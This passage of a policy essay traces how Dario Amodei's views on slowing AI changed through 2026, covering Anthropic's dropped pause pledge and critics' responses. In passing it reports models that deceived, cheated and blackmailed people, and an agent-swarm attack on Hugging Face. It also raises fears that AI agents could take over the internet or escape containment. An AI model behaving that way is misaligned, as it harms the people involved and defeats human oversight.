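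Amodei's position on autocracies changed much less. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and hold back its adversaries, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. In the January essay he still wanted democracies to keep a lead and still supported chip controls, and Greenblatt objected to the treatment of authoritarian states in both essays. But Amodei now added that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He also proposed measures for AI companies and governments at home, such as disclosure laws and limits on surveillance, which had little place in the 2024 essay because it was about AI's benefits.

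Amodei was already cool towards pessimists in 2024. He complained then that the few people who discussed radical AI futures did so in an excessively "sci-fi" style, which made outsiders take them less seriously. His 2026 warning against "doomerism" applied the same complaint to predictions of disaster.

### What pessimists had asked him for

Some pessimists who discussed the 2024 essay online thought its omissions misled readers. One pointed out that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Amodei's website or Anthropic's. The company wrote of "catastrophic" risk instead, a term that can cover damage of $100 million. The commenter plainly doubted that an equally thorough account of the threats to humanity's existence would follow. Another reader defended the essay, saying it described the good outcome, as Amodei had said it would.

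The January essay met this request, fifteen months later. Amodei wrote at length about the dangers, including the possibility that AI would exterminate humanity.

Amodei responded less fully to a commenter who asked why he pictured the first five to ten years after powerful AI as a world of a million systems only slightly smarter than the best humans. The January essay still mostly didn't consider AI more capable than the "country of geniuses", and Greenblatt and Mowshowitz made the same complaint. The commenter had added that if Amodei expected people to hold AI back on purpose, he should say so. Amodei had hinted at this in another 2024 footnote, where he wrote that people can handle only so much change at once and that the pace he described was probably near the limit. He discussed holding AI back more openly in January, though only as a slight moderation, and devoted an essay to it in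 September.

Another commenter found it hard to distinguish what Amodei believed in 2024 from what he thought it expedient to publish. The same caution applies to the later essays, since each was also an attempt to influence policymakers.

Mowshowitz judged Amodei's January essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work", yet it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. These judgments are compatible because politicians had lost interest in AI risk since 2024, and Amodei could have done the same. Mowshowitz also disliked the essay's commitment to racing, but said that anyone judging Anthropic should already have taken this into account. Bensinger criticized Amodei's public messaging more harshly, for example in his complaint about the 25% figure.

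### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic had promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to stop if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, four weeks after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new policy relied more on published safety plans and risk reports.

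The company previously had to stop if safeguards were missing, but the new rule lets it continue without them as long as a rival is close behind, which is when it will be most tempted to cut corners. Amodei's argument in January leads to the same conclusion. If others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, he argued, a company that stops alone gives up its influence and barely delays the technology.

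Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included the change in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and describes Amodei's reply, which listed Anthropic's support for SB 53, its delay of the release of Mythos, its clash with the US Department of War and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they don't replace the pledge, which was meant to spare outsiders from having to guess whether it would do so again.

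Pessimists disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, in which case humanity's chances depend on having companies at the frontier that take alignment seriously, and SURA would remove those companies. Mowshowitz answers that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. Anthropic can use Alexander's argument to explain why it shouldn't stop alone, but the argument is less useful for explaining why the company promised to do so and then withdrew the promise. Rivals and governments have to trust each other's promises if they are ever to slow down together.

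### The three steps of September

In June, Amodei called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but he still wrote "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" about anything stricter. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow AI down. In his September essay, Amodei went further and asked the world to slow it down.

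Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. CzechCrunch, in *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, lists a desk, an access card, a company laptop and the tools that internal risk teams use. The evaluators can publish what they find, and the company has no say over the text. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
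2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. A model that could escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, Amodei asked the US government to oversee the arrangement and grant an exemption.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, and his continued support for chip controls.

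The first step is meant to let companies check that their rivals are keeping an agreement, which was one of the things Amodei had found missing in January. It doesn't slow anything by itself, because evaluators can only confirm limits that somebody has set. The other two steps depend on people Amodei doesn't control.

Amodei also explained why he had opposed a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that another year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

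This is a reasonable account of what alignment researchers could have learned in 2023, but governments could also have used the time to design inspections or negotiate. The argument also implies that extra time would already have been valuable in January, when Amodei's essay described models that had deceived, cheated and blackmailed people.

### How the pessimists answered

The essay gave pessimists some hope but didn't persuade them that the plan was adequate. Mowshowitz's *The Curve Bends You*, written after an AI conference in the autumn, described a mixture of good spirits and terror. He summarised the companies' plan as making current AI behave through careful engineering, then having that AI work out how to align its successors. He thought the second part was probably suicidal, because alignment is one of the hardest things to delegate and mistakes would grow from one generation to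 the next. He also thought the companies were moving so fast that they feared they couldn't manage even the first part. He believed a slower pace might let them carry out the plan properly, but he would rather they didn't carry it out at all.

Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen this period. He said Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version and had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security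 and alignment.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed this as a step in the right direction. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he used the project's forecasting model to estimate how much time the measures would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

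These are median estimates from a critic's model, with wide uncertainty. Still, even under generous assumptions, Amodei's suggested speed limit gains less than half a year, which falls short of the extra year or two that he had said in September could make a great difference. The safety thresholds might gain more if regulators set them high enough and enforced them, but Lifland prefers a direct cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

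Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In Amodei's plan, the domestic slowdown doesn't wait for an international agreement, which he expects to be the hardest step.

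Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported most of the proposals but doubted that they would constrain companies much. He couldn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find difficult to game. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had fallen short of their promise of employee-like access because they had intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report reflect the same conflict. He strongly agreed with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to do more. Amodei's position was also a welcome contrast with a draft Anthropic bill leaked earlier in the autumn, which Calvin said would override significant parts of state law.

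Some politicians wanted a ban. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams quotes him in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In December, Mowshowitz reached a similar position in *Being Against Handoverism*, arguing that the companies have no stable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge of it, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. If he is right, a slowdown would only delay the loss of control unless someone used the time to find a better plan.

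### Reversal, extension or new evidence

Amodei's September position looks like a reversal by his own figures. In June he thought another year or two of scaling would probably produce powerful AI. An extra year or two would roughly double that wait, which is hard to call slight. He had also written in January that he couldn't see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop, but in September he wanted democracies to seek limits with them.

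The structure of Amodei's plan stayed the same. In January he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to work on safety and to restrain the race between their own companies. A delay of a year or two might fit within the few years' lead that he hoped chip controls would provide. Engadget, in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, noted that Anthropic had called for a slowdown earlier in the year. In September he ruled out a halt as firmly as before.

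Amodei says that events changed his mind, and the timing supports him, since he was still urging patience in June. He had said in January that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of danger, and the attack on Hugging Face provided some. The acceleration of AI research is a less convincing reason, because he had also predicted in January that the feedback loop would speed up rapidly in the coming months. It should have changed his mind only to the extent that it came sooner or was stronger than he expected.

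But Amodei's objection in January was that rivals would carry on regardless, and evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't answer that. He needed evidence that rivals might agree to slow down, and he soon had some from within democracies. The Indian Express, in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all accepted the need for a slower pace, and that Altman didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption from competition law before slowing down. But Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Romero also points out that worry about AI had become mainstream by September and that the American lead looked secure, so it had become easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown. This fits Greenblatt's guess in January that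 Amodei's public position depended partly on what he thought politicians would accept.

In September, Amodei therefore did change his view of how much slowing was worth attempting, and the summer's events explain most of the timing. The new view extended his existing strategy, and he has not explained why China would now be easier to persuade.

Amodei's position on a full pause has, if anything, hardened. He called it untenable in January and "both infeasible and undesirable" in November. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove only the first reason, which suggests that he wouldn't. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.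 But he doesn't say what evidence would convince him, and since February the company has had no rule that would oblige it to stop while a competitor was close behind.
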